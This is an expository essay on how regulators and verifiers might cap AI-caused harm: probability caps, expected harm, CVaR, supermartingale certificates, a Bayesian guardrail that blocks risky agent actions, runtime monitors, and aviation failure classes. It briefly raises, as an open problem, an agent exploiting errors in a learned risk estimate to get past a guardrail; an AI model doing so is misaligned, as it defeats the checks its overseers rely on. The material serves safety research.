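Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives a reason to prefer the shared fate. If everyone will be equally well off in every outcome, the population is in the position of a single person taking a risk. If all its members would accept that risk, an evaluator who forbids it is being more cautious than anyone affected wants. Fleurbaey acknowledges that some readers will want to avoid a universal disaster no matter what. He suspects that they are thinking of the danger to later generations, and replies that the evaluator should already be counting those generations'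 interests.

Fleurbaey's method first calculates, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. An unequal outcome gets a level below its average well-being, because the method treats inequality as a defect. The method then averages these levels over the possible outcomes.

For C and D, let a survivor's well-being be 1 and a victim's 0, and let the equivalent level be the square of the proportion who survive, which is one of the formulas the method allows. If C kills someone, the level falls from 1 to 0.9999², or about 0.9998. This loss of 0.0002 has a probability of 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.00002. D's disaster takes the level from 1 to 0 with a probability of 0.00001, so its expected loss is 0.00001, which makes C twice as bad as D by this measure.

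But this result depends on who is counted in the population. If the analyst also includes the rest of the world's eight billion people, whom neither plan can affect, the victims of D no longer share a fate with everyone else. The expected losses of C and D are then almost equal, at about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Fleurbaey admits that his approach makes it hard to judge a group separately from everyone else, and that even the well-being of the dead might affect a decision about the living. This is awkward for a verifier, because someone would have to decide how many unaffected people to include before it could compare two plans for one town.

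The weight given to equality after the event is also disputable. Sarin combines equality with a catastrophe-averse score, the square of the proportion killed. In that model, "both or neither" beats "exactly one" only if equality gets more than a quarter of the weight that deaths get, and the model doesn't determine that weight. Some of the appeal of a shared fate also comes from Schelling's point about mourning, which the analyst can count as a further harm. The remaining argument is that it is bad for some people to die while others live, even when nobody grieves, and that seems a weak reason to prefer a plan that could kill all 10,000.

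### What people choose

If catastrophe aversion were widespread, a regulator might adopt it simply because the public wants it. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies that put people in the position of a social planner with lives at stake. Of the 19 results they list, 13 suggest that people accept catastrophes, three suggest that people are averse to them, and three are mixed.

In one of these studies, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed. Rheinberger and Treich report that 67% thought the separate accidents worse, although anyone who thought the two equally bad would also have had to disagree with the statement. When the same people had to allocate a safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents.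 A Swedish study of traffic safety found that the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death, while public administrators were split, with about 40% on each side and 20% indifferent.

Rheinberger's own experiment on road accidents gave an estimated exponent of 0.84 on the number of deaths. With that exponent, an accident that kills 100 people is only about 48 times as bad as an accident that kills one.

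Other designs gave the opposite result. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), replying to Keeney, asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified member of a group of 100 and an independent 1-in-100 risk of death for each member. The independent risks have a 26% chance of killing two or more people. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

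Keller and Sarin also described an island where 100 people needed a scarce serum. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the 50 southerners with a 15% chance. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which Rheinberger and Treich count as accepting catastrophe. This is weak evidence, because the variance of the death toll is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones, a difference that no participant is likely to have noticed. Participants' views on which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so the experiment mainly shows that people dislike favouring one group over another.

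People's answers can depend more on a question's wording than on any settled attitude. In a well-known problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leads to exactly 400 deaths, and the other has a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. James Druckman found that 68% chose the certain result when the question mentioned only lives saved, 23% when it mentioned only deaths, and 43% when it mentioned both. A regulator who wanted to follow public opinion would have to decide which wording measured it.

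The type of hazard matters too. A Japanese study of power generation found strong aversion to nuclear catastrophes, and 22 senior French officials responsible for local safety were also strongly averse to large accidents. In Rheinberger's study of roads, by contrast, participants said afterwards that they would hold the planner accountable for many small accidents but regarded a rare large one as chance. This supports Slovic and colleagues' argument that people respond to more than the number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich list the paper by Slovic and colleagues among the evidence for accepting catastrophe, but Slovic and colleagues conclude that analysts should stop modelling social impact by the number of deaths alone.

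Political decisions sometimes look far more averse to large disasters than survey responses do. *Evaluating Technological Risk* (Lathrop, 1981) describes a plan for a liquefied gas terminal at Oxnard, California. A consulting firm found the site very safe, but its analysis also mentioned an extremely improbable accident that could kill up to 70,000 people. That figure dominated the political debate, and the state eventually required a remote site. This may show an aversion to large disasters, or only that people didn't believe the accident was so improbable.

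All of the surveys use hypothetical scenarios, most of which involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. They are reasonable evidence against the claim that the public demands a steep penalty for ordinary multiple-death accidents, but they provide little if any evidence about disasters that could cause a society to collapse, where the case for extra weight is strongest.

### Protecting individuals instead of limiting totals

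The positions so far all involve adding up harm in some way. Someone who thinks in terms of boundaries may reject this, because each violation wrongs a particular person and nobody suffers the total. On this view, a plan has to be acceptable to each person it endangers, regardless of how many others are in the same position.

Robert Nozick saw that risk makes trouble for this view. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how small a probability of crossing a person's boundary still violates that person's rights. He suggested that the cut-off might fall as the harm grows. An act would then violate a person's rights if

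p × h ≥ v

where p is the probability of harm to that person, h is the size of the harm and v is a value that is the same for all acts. This is a limit on expected harm for each person. If a death counts as 1, a broken arm as 0.001 and v is one in a million, then nobody may impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on another person, but a risk of breaking an arm is permissible until it reaches one in a thousand.

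Nozick doubted that a believer in natural rights could find the right threshold v. An obvious candidate is the smallest harm that violates someone's rights when it is certain to happen. But in the tradition he was discussing, even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. If a death is as bad as losing ten million dollars, losing a penny is a billionth as bad, so imposing even a one-in-a-billion risk of death would be forbidden. A larger v avoids this but permits small thefts unless a separate rule forbids them. Exhaled breath and trace toxins raise a similar problem, except that here the threshold applies to expected harm.

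C and D tie under Nozick's limit when all 10,000 people are equally exposed, because each person's expected harm is 0.00001 under either plan. If C instead endangers only one identified worker, that worker's expected harm is 0.1, which is 10,000 times anyone's under D, so C is much worse. Both versions of C have the same distribution of total harm L, so any measure that uses only L gives them the same score.

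Huemer's example of the soldier and the ten cities also applies to Nozick's limit, because the limit restricts each person's risk and not the total. If plan A puts one worker at risk and plan B puts 10,000 people at the same risk, the limit permits both plans or neither, since no one under B has a stronger complaint than the worker under A. A defender of individual rights can accept the limit as an account of who has been wronged, but it is harder to accept as a complete rule for approving plans.

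#### Scanlon's case against summing

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a related view, contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. On this view, the only valid objections to a principle are based on what it would do to an individual, so many people's small objections don't add up to a large one.

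Scanlon's best-known example concerns Jones, who works in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match, which has an hour left. If pleasures and pains add up across people, enough disappointed viewers would justify leaving Jones there until the match ends. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him at once however many people are watching, because no single viewer would suffer a comparable harm.

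Scanlon would still save the larger group when the harms are equally serious, because an additional person could reasonably object to a principle that gave their presence no weight. His restriction therefore has little effect on C and D as long as every unit is a death, but it matters when L puts different kinds of harm on one scale. If a death counts as 10,000 bruises, a plan that will kill one person and a plan that will bruise 10,000 people both have L = 10,000. Expected harm, CVaR and every other function of L must give the two plans the same score, and Scanlon would say that the scale itself is wrong.

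#### Before or after the outcome

Scanlon's view is easiest to apply when people know who will be harmed. In a city that allows driving, some pedestrian will almost certainly die this year, but no one knows who, and much of what drivers gain is minor convenience. If the objection to driving is that pedestrian's death, it outweighs any driver's convenience, and driving looks impermissible. Driving is easier to justify if the objection is only the small risk each pedestrian faces, especially since pedestrians benefit from traffic too.

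Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of full recovery and a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. The second vaccine is probably better for each child when judged *ex ante*, before anybody knows the outcome, and a parent could reasonably choose it. But it will almost certainly leave about 1,000 children dead who could have lived with a limp, which counts against it when judged *ex post*, by what finally happens to people. Frick defends the *ex ante* judgement. Scanlon took the *ex post* side in his book, though he later moved towards the other.

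Fleurbaey shows that *ex ante* reasoning can go badly wrong in welfare economics. Suppose climate change will either help the high latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the reverse, and both outcomes would be much worse overall than no change. If everyone has an equal chance of gaining and losing, each person's expected well-being may not fall, and an evaluator who looks only at individual prospects would then call the change harmless. Yet the evaluator already knows that both possible outcomes are worse than no change. Fleurbaey compares disregarding this knowledge to ignoring an omniscient friend's advice when one can work out in advance what the friend would say.

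For a purely *ex ante* contractualist, any objection to D applies equally to C, since each person runs the same risk. An *ex post* contractualist considers the complaint of someone who has died. One way to allow for uncertainty is to discount that complaint by the chance that anyone will have it, which is 0.1 for C and 0.00001 for D. This makes C 10,000 times worse, so it ranks the two as the probability cap does. But that ranking depends on counting only one complaint, however many people die. If each of D's 10,000 victims counts, as Scanlon's treatment of equal harms suggests, C and D are tied again, because 0.1 × 1 and 0.00001 × 10,000 both equal 0.1.

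## Estimating and certifying rare, severe outcomes

Even if people prefer a measure on moral grounds, a verifier can use it only if someone can prove an upper bound on it, or at least estimate it. The four measures differ in how much it takes to bound or estimate them.

| Measure | Information needed about harm | Quantity to bound |
|---|---|---|
| Probability cap | Which states count as violations | One probability |
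| Expected harm | How much harm each step can add | One average |
| CVaR | How much harm each step can add, and the total so far | One average, above a threshold |
| F-N criterion line | How many people each accident would kill | One frequency for each level of severity |

A proof about any of them also needs a world model that gives the probability of moving from each state to the next.

### Certificates for probabilities and averages

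Simulation can't cover every possible run of a system that has infinitely many states or no fixed end. A supermartingale certificate replaces simulating whole runs with checking single steps. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game.

In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) describe a certificate made of a safe region and a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state. V must be at least 1 in every state outside the safe region. From any state inside the region, the expected value of V after the next step must be no higher than its current value. If both conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the value of V at the starting state.

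To see why, suppose each run stops when it leaves the region. V never rises on average, so its average final value is at most V(start). The final value is at least 1 for runs that left and at least 0 for the others, so this average is at least the chance of leaving. The chance of leaving is therefore at most V(start).

Abate and colleagues illustrate the method with a number that rises by 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise falls by 1. Let the number be a robot's distance from a ledge, and let 0 be a violation. The function V(x) = (49/51)^x equals 1 at the ledge, and from any other distance its expected next value is

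0.51 × (49/51)^(x+1) + 0.49 × (49/51)^(x−1) = (49/51)^x

A robot that starts 10 steps from the ledge therefore has at most a 67% chance of reaching it, however long the robot keeps moving. One that starts 100 steps away has at most a 1.8% chance. To meet a 1% cap, the robot has to start at least 116 steps away.

Finding V is usually much harder than checking it. This suits a gatekeeper, because an untrusted AI could search for the certificate and a simpler program could check it. Abate and colleagues search among polynomials of a chosen degree, where a higher degree gives a tighter bound but takes more computation. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026), which the Safeguarded AI programme partly funded, proves that suitable certificates exist for a broad class of requirements on systems with countably many states. The certified bound can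 come as close as desired to the true probability. Earlier rules of this kind for such requirements didn't guarantee that a safe system had a certificate. But the theorem doesn't make a certificate easy to find for something as complicated as an electricity grid.

A similar argument bounds expected harm. The function h must never be negative and, in every state, must be at least as large as the expected harm from the next step plus the expected value of h afterwards. Adding up the steps shows that the expected harm of the whole run is at most h(start). *Cost Analysis of Nondeterministic Probabilistic Programs* (2019) uses polynomials of this kind to bound the cost of running a program.

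For example, a delivery robot might have a 0.001 chance of causing five units of harm on each trip, and a 0.1 chance of finishing its work after each trip. Let h be 0.05 while the robot is working and 0 once it has finished. The next trip adds 0.005 of expected harm, and the expected value of h afterwards is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. These sum to 0.05, the value of h before the trip. If each injury were ten times as severe, h would have to be 0.5, but a certificate for the chance of any injury would stay the same.

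### CVaR and criterion lines over time

Expected harm is convenient in sequential decisions because the expected total is the sum of the expected harms at each step. Harm that has already happened adds the same amount to every option, so the best next action depends only on the present state. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes that CVaR generally lacks this property.

By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, minimizing CVaR means minimizing the expected amount by which total harm exceeds some threshold t. Suppose t is 10 and an AI has to choose between action X, which is certain to cause 2 units of harm, and action Y, which has a 10% chance of causing 11 units. If the run has been harmless so far, X keeps the total below the threshold, while Y has an expected excess of 0.1, so X is better. If the run has already caused 10 units, all further harm is above the threshold. X then adds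 2 units and Y adds an average of 1.1, so Y is better. The AI and its surroundings may be in the same state in both cases, so a policy that depends only on that state can't choose correctly in both.

Bäuerle and Ott solved this in 2011 by adding the running total to the state. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that the original method gives a learning system feedback only at the end of a run. Their version gives feedback at every step. Because the running total is continuous, they round it to a grid and bound the resulting error. A finer grid reduces the error but makes the problem larger, since 1,000 levels of harm multiply the number of states by 1,000.

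A verifier can use the enlarged state to certify CVaR as well. The formula takes the minimum over t, so any fixed t gives an upper bound:

CVaR_α(L) ≤ t + (1/α) × E[max(L − t, 0)]

The verifier can therefore choose one t and look for a function h that bounds the final excess over t. The bound holds for any t, though a poor choice makes it looser.

Applying CVaR afresh at every step avoids the need for the running total. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that the best policy then depends only on the present state. But the resulting score is no longer the average of the worst runs, and it can be far too high. If a robot has an independent 1% chance of causing one unit of harm in each of 100 steps, its stepwise 1% CVaR is 100, as if it caused harm at every step. The 1% CVaR of its total harm is only about 4.4.

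Certifying that a plan meets an F-N criterion line takes several bounds, because a single number doesn't determine the whole curve. To bound F(N), a verifier can count each accident that kills N or more people as one and certify a bound on the expected total. Covering every N up to 10,000 this way would take 10,000 certificates. But F never rises with N, so a bound at one level also holds at every higher level, and a few well-chosen levels may be enough. For plan E and the line F ≤ 0.1/N, bounds at 1, 2, 11, 101 and 1,001 deaths would be enough if the model rules out more than 10,000. Bounds at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would not, because the bound at 10 would also have to meet the limit for 99 deaths, which is about a tenth of the limit for 10.

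### What test runs can show

The simplest case for a verifier who has only test runs is a system that has never caused a violation. If each run independently has probability p of causing a violation, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean runs the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

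About 300 clean trials therefore support a 1% cap, and Dalrymple's example cap of one in ten thousand needs about 30,000. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, cite a standard of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft. Supporting that by testing alone would take three billion clean flight hours, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any violation and that the trials resemble real use. He, Fan and colleagues warn that differences between a simulator and the world can make a system look safer than it is.

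Clean trials also provide no information about severity. Three hundred harmless runs are about as likely under plan A as under plan B. If an engineer knows that harm can't exceed M, n harmless runs bound expected harm at 3M/n. With M = 10,000, this bound is 100 after 300 runs and falls to 1 only after 30,000. The bound on the 1% CVaR after 300 runs is even weaker, at 10,000, because the worst 1% of outcomes could all involve the largest harm.

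CVaR is difficult to estimate directly because few samples reach the tail. Only the worst 100 of 10,000 simulated years count toward the 1% CVaR. Under plan D, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 years contains a disaster, and the estimated CVaR is then 0. A single disaster makes the estimate 100, so this experiment can never produce the true value of 10. Expected harm has the same problem, because the estimate is either 0 or at least 1 and the true value is 0.1. An analyst can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, but only if the model already includes those conditions.

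#### Scoring forecasts of the tail

A regulator may also want to know which of two forecasters is better at predicting harm. A common method is to give each forecast a penalty that depends on what happened, then compare average penalties. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a quantity elicitable if some penalty makes reporting its true value the only way to minimize the expected penalty. Squared error does this for an average, and therefore for the probability of a violation, which is the average of a variable that is 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise. VaR is also elicitable when its value is unique, but Gneiting proved that CVaR is not.

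Plan C shows why. Its 1% CVaR is 1, and so is that of a plan with a 0.0001 chance of causing 100 units of harm. Suppose that, for each plan, a forecast of 1 gave the lowest expected penalty. If a fair coin decides which plan to run, the expected penalty for any forecast is the average of its expected penalties under the two plans, so 1 is still the best forecast. But the 1% CVaR of this mixture is about 1.5, so an honest forecaster would have a higher expected penalty than one who reported 1.

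Some people used this result to argue for preferring VaR. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) largely removed that argument by proving that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, show how to use the joint result to compare banks' forecasts. A regulator can therefore ask each forecaster for both numbers. Elicitability doesn't affect whether a verifier can prove an upper bound on CVaR. The more serious obstacle for AI is that comparing forecasts requires many outcomes, and a regulator can't wait for a series of catastrophes.

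### When the calculation is wrong

A certificate may give a probability far smaller than any test could confirm, but the calculation behind it may contain an error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X, given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the overall probability, making it about 1,000 times the reported figure.

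Ord and colleagues give some evidence that one in a thousand is too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, according to one statistical model. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the yearly risk from a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error in each would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

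That analysis did have a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed a history in which the Earth was destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Their estimate was below 10⁻¹² a year, so the flaw had not concealed a danger. The example supports the claim that expert arguments fail, but it also suggests that P(X, given not A) can be very small. Ord and colleagues accept that this probability is the hardest to estimate. They also consider the objection that an error could equally mean less risk, and reply that almost any probability is higher than one in a billion.

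How much model error matters depends on the limit. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a violation hardly affects whether a plan meets a 1% cap. But the line F ≤ 0.1/N² allows an accident with 10,000 deaths only once in a billion years, and no single argument is reliable enough to show that a plan meets that limit. Expected harm is also sensitive to model error when the stakes are enormous. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, changing its probability from one in a billion to one in a million raises expected deaths from 8 to 8,000.

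Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws in an argument into those in the background theory, in the model of the particular problem and in the calculation. A computer-checked certificate can nearly eliminate calculation errors, but it does little about flaws in the theory or the model. A second, independent argument helps more, because both would have to fail. Two certificates based on the same world model are not independent.

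### Sets of models and worst-case averages

A credal set allows for some model error, because a plan has to pass under every distribution in it. CVaR has the same mathematical form, since Artzner and colleagues' theorem makes every coherent measure a worst-case average over some set of distributions. For CVaR at fraction α,

CVaR_α(L) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[L]

where E_Q[L] is the expected harm if Q is correct, and 𝒬 contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its original probability.

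With α = 1%, an adversary who wants to make plan E look as bad as possible can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 100. The adversary starts with the most harmful outcomes and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. The chances of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units rise to 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, which leaves nothing for the milder outcomes. The expected harm is then

0.9 × 10 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.009 × 1,000 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 37

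which is plan E's 1% CVaR. A limit on the 1% CVaR is therefore the same as a limit on expected harm for someone who suspects that the model understates any outcome's probability by a factor of up to 100.

A verifier can combine both kinds of caution by taking the highest CVaR over a credal set. *Toward a Scalable Upper Bound for a CVaR-LQ Problem* (2021) does something similar for a control system whose disturbances have an uncertain distribution. If experts put the probability of plan D's disaster between 0.00001 and 0.0001, D's 1% CVaR ranges from 10 to 100, and the verifier uses 100.

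But weighting the tail with CVaR can correct only for hazards that a model underestimates, not for those it omits. If the original distribution gives a disaster a probability of zero, multiplying that by 100 still gives zero. Accounting for an omitted hazard requires a credal set containing a model that includes it, so somebody has to identify the hazard first.

### Bayesian bounds on harm

The credal set is also hard to choose. If the set is too small, it may exclude the truth, and if it is too large, some member will predict a disaster for almost every action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose using data to choose the set. Their system starts with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as observations arrive. They treat harm as a yes-or-no event, and a guardrail blocks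 an action if any sufficiently plausible theory assigns too high a probability to harm.

To select plausible theories, the method ranks them by their current probabilities. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the fraction in CVaR.) If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. The highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's probability is a supermartingale, meaning that it never rises on average.

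Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.32 and 0.08, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.5. With α = 0.1, the method drops the third theory and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.05, it keeps all three and the bound is 50%. The weighted average is about 4.7%, so a badly chosen α can make the guardrail less cautious than that average. Choosing α safely requires knowing roughly how probable the true theory was at the outset, and the guarantee fails if the true theory was not on the list.

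Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions, and a reward above a certain level causes a fatal explosion. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few deaths but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. Intermediate values performed much like the weighted average. The game is weak evidence that the method would be useful in practice, but it does show that the choice of α matters a great deal. The limit also applied to each action separately, and Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, give about a 93% chance of dying.

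The mathematics also works when harm varies in severity instead of being defined as yes or no. If the set of plausible theories contains the true one, the highest expected harm or CVaR under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true value. Bengio and colleagues leave harder problems open, including how to find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a learned estimate of risk.

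Later work has made progress on related problems, though mostly still for yes-or-no requirements. He and colleagues argue that developers of robots and autonomous vehicles should prove that the failure rate is below a threshold and keep lowering it, because proving safety in every scenario is impractical. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger that a certificate stops being valid because the world differs from the model. It describes a monitor that observes the deployed system and places imaginary bets that the certificate's value is rising on average when it should not. While the certificate's conditions hold, these bets have no expected profit, so the chance that the monitor's imaginary wealth ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The monitor raises an alarm if that happens.

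In one example, a robot is expected to slip on a quarter of its steps. If the monitor bets all its wealth on each step, a slip multiplies that wealth by 1.75 and a normal step multiplies it by 0.75, so on average it gains nothing at the expected slip rate. If slips become twice as common, its wealth typically grows a hundredfold in about 34 steps, enough to raise an alarm with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The monitor can therefore use ordinary slips to detect that the model is wrong before a serious accident happens. It has much less evidence if the first sign of the error is a catastrophe.

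## Limits for several levels of severity, and who sets them

A regulator can set a separate cap for each of a few classes of severity instead of one cap for all violations. These caps are still easy to state and check, and they can allow bruises more often than deaths. An F-N criterion line sets a limit for every number of deaths, but a short list of classes is simpler, and aviation has used one for decades.

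### Aircraft failure classes

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying airliners, sorts failure conditions into five classes. A failure condition is a state that results from one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. Conditions with worse effects have a lower permitted probability per flight hour.

| Class | Worst effect on passengers and others | Permitted probability per flight hour |
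|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The limits are approximate. For the two worst classes, the FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three times the limit.

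The FAA wrote these limits for aircraft systems, but they can also be applied to the five plans. Suppose each unit of harm is a death and each plan runs for all 8,760 hours of the year. Plan A then kills one person with a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is close enough to the hazardous limit to pass. Plan D's disaster has a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, so it passes as a catastrophic condition. Plans B, C and E each exceed at least one limit by a factor of about 100. Plan B therefore fails, although it would pass a 1% cap on any violation. Plan C also fails, but if its unit of harm were a minor injury, it would be in the major class and its probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour would be acceptable.

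#### The step between classes

Plan D passes because the worst severity class has no upper bound. An accident that kills two people and one that kills 10,000 have the same probability limit, so within this class the limit doesn't depend on severity, which is the same problem a single probability cap has. This matters less for aircraft than it would for AI, because an airliner carries a few hundred people at most and a crash seldom kills many more on the ground.

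A different problem is that a limit that falls by a factor of 100 between the class for one death and the class for two can reward a change that increases the expected number of deaths. A design that kills two passengers with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour fails. An engineer can make it pass by changing it so that it kills only one passenger but with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour, although the expected number of deaths is then five times as high.

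More classes would reduce both problems. Ten classes, each covering a tenfold range, would reach from a single death to the death of all eight billion people alive. But even narrow classes can allow more expected deaths than a smooth line. Suppose a regulator takes the line F ≤ 0.1/N, reads off the limits at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, and keeps each limit constant until the next one applies. A plan could then have accidents with 9, 99, 999 and 9,999 deaths as often as the limits for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 allow. Its expected deaths could reach 3.6 a year, compared with 0.98 under the smooth line and 0.46 for plan E.

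#### Where one in a billion came from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that about a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all such failures together. Analysing every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each a hundredth of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

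This divides a risk budget equally among the conditions, and it controls the total risk only while the assumption about their number holds. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, system failures could cause a severe accident once in a million hours, as often as the authority estimated for all causes. An applicant could also raise the permitted total by dividing one condition into ten, a problem shared by Farmer's line for reactors.

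The FAA has other defences against this. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and several failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Meeting the number is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The independence requirement makes the number easier to support, because two independent failures with a chance of about 1 in 32,000 each on a one-hour flight have a joint chance of about one in a billion. Two copies of the same AI model would have trouble meeting that requirement, since they share their errors. A regulator who borrowed only the table of probabilities would leave out rules that much of its effectiveness depends on.

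### A cap combined with an average

Another way to keep a cap while responding to severity is to apply it only to catastrophes and add a limit on expected harm:

P(L > 5,000) ≤ ε and E[L] ≤ d

With d = 1, the second condition rejects a plan certain to kill 4,999 people, which a cap on catastrophes alone would allow. It also limits larger catastrophes more strictly, so the probability that eight billion people die can be at most one in eight billion.

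With ε = 0.0001 and d = 1, plan B fails both conditions and the other four plans pass both. The cap adds very little here because if harm exceeds 5,000 with probability p, expected harm is more than 5,000p, so a limit of 1 already keeps p below 0.0002. A cap on catastrophes makes a difference only if it is well below d divided by the threshold. With ε = 0.000001, D and E also fail, and C now ranks above D although their expected harm is equal. A strict cap is a simple way to express catastrophe aversion without choosing an exponent for the number of deaths.

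Because it is so simple, it brings back the step at the threshold. With the stricter cap, a plan with a 0.0002 chance of killing 4,999 people passes, and a plan with a 0.000002 chance of killing 5,001 fails, although the first has 100 times the expected deaths. A regulator would at least know the limit of this problem, because no plan that passes can have an expected harm above 1 death.

A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) can replace the limit on expected harm, but its effect depends on which violations the probability cap covers. If the cap limits the probability of any violation to 1%, all the harm falls within the worst 1% of outcomes, so a limit of 50 on the 1% CVaR is equivalent to a limit of 0.5 on expected harm.

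If the cap covers only catastrophes, the CVaR limit adds a further restriction, but a plan that causes 50 units of harm every year still passes both tests. The cap may also be redundant. A 1% CVaR of at most 50 already keeps the chance of harm above 5,000 below 0.0001, because a larger chance would by itself push the tail average over 50.

The table shows what the main versions do with the five plans.

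| Plan | Aircraft classes | P(L > 5,000) ≤ 0.0001 and E[L] ≤ 1 | P(L > 5,000) ≤ 0.000001 and E[L] ≤ 1 | P(L > 0) ≤ 0.01 and 1% CVaR ≤ 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| C | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| E | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

All four criteria admit A and reject B, while the plain 1% cap does not do both. They give different verdicts on C, D and E, mostly because of the numbers used in the criteria, so anyone who could choose those numbers could get almost any verdict on these three plans.

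Combining the probability cap with expected harm is the easiest option to apply to many plans at once, because a regulator can budget both quantities by adding up each one across the plans. It can still miss failures that are each below the threshold but happen together, such as those caused by a defect shared by 1,000 copies of plan A.

### Who chooses the numbers

A regulator set the 10⁻⁹ limit without a vote by passengers, working from the accident record and two rough assumptions. The FAA has kept it because the resulting safety in service remains acceptable. Many uses of AI have no comparable record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, cites emergency response and urgent medical triage as areas where society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate. It argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should set the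 rate, and that no major jurisdiction has yet set one.

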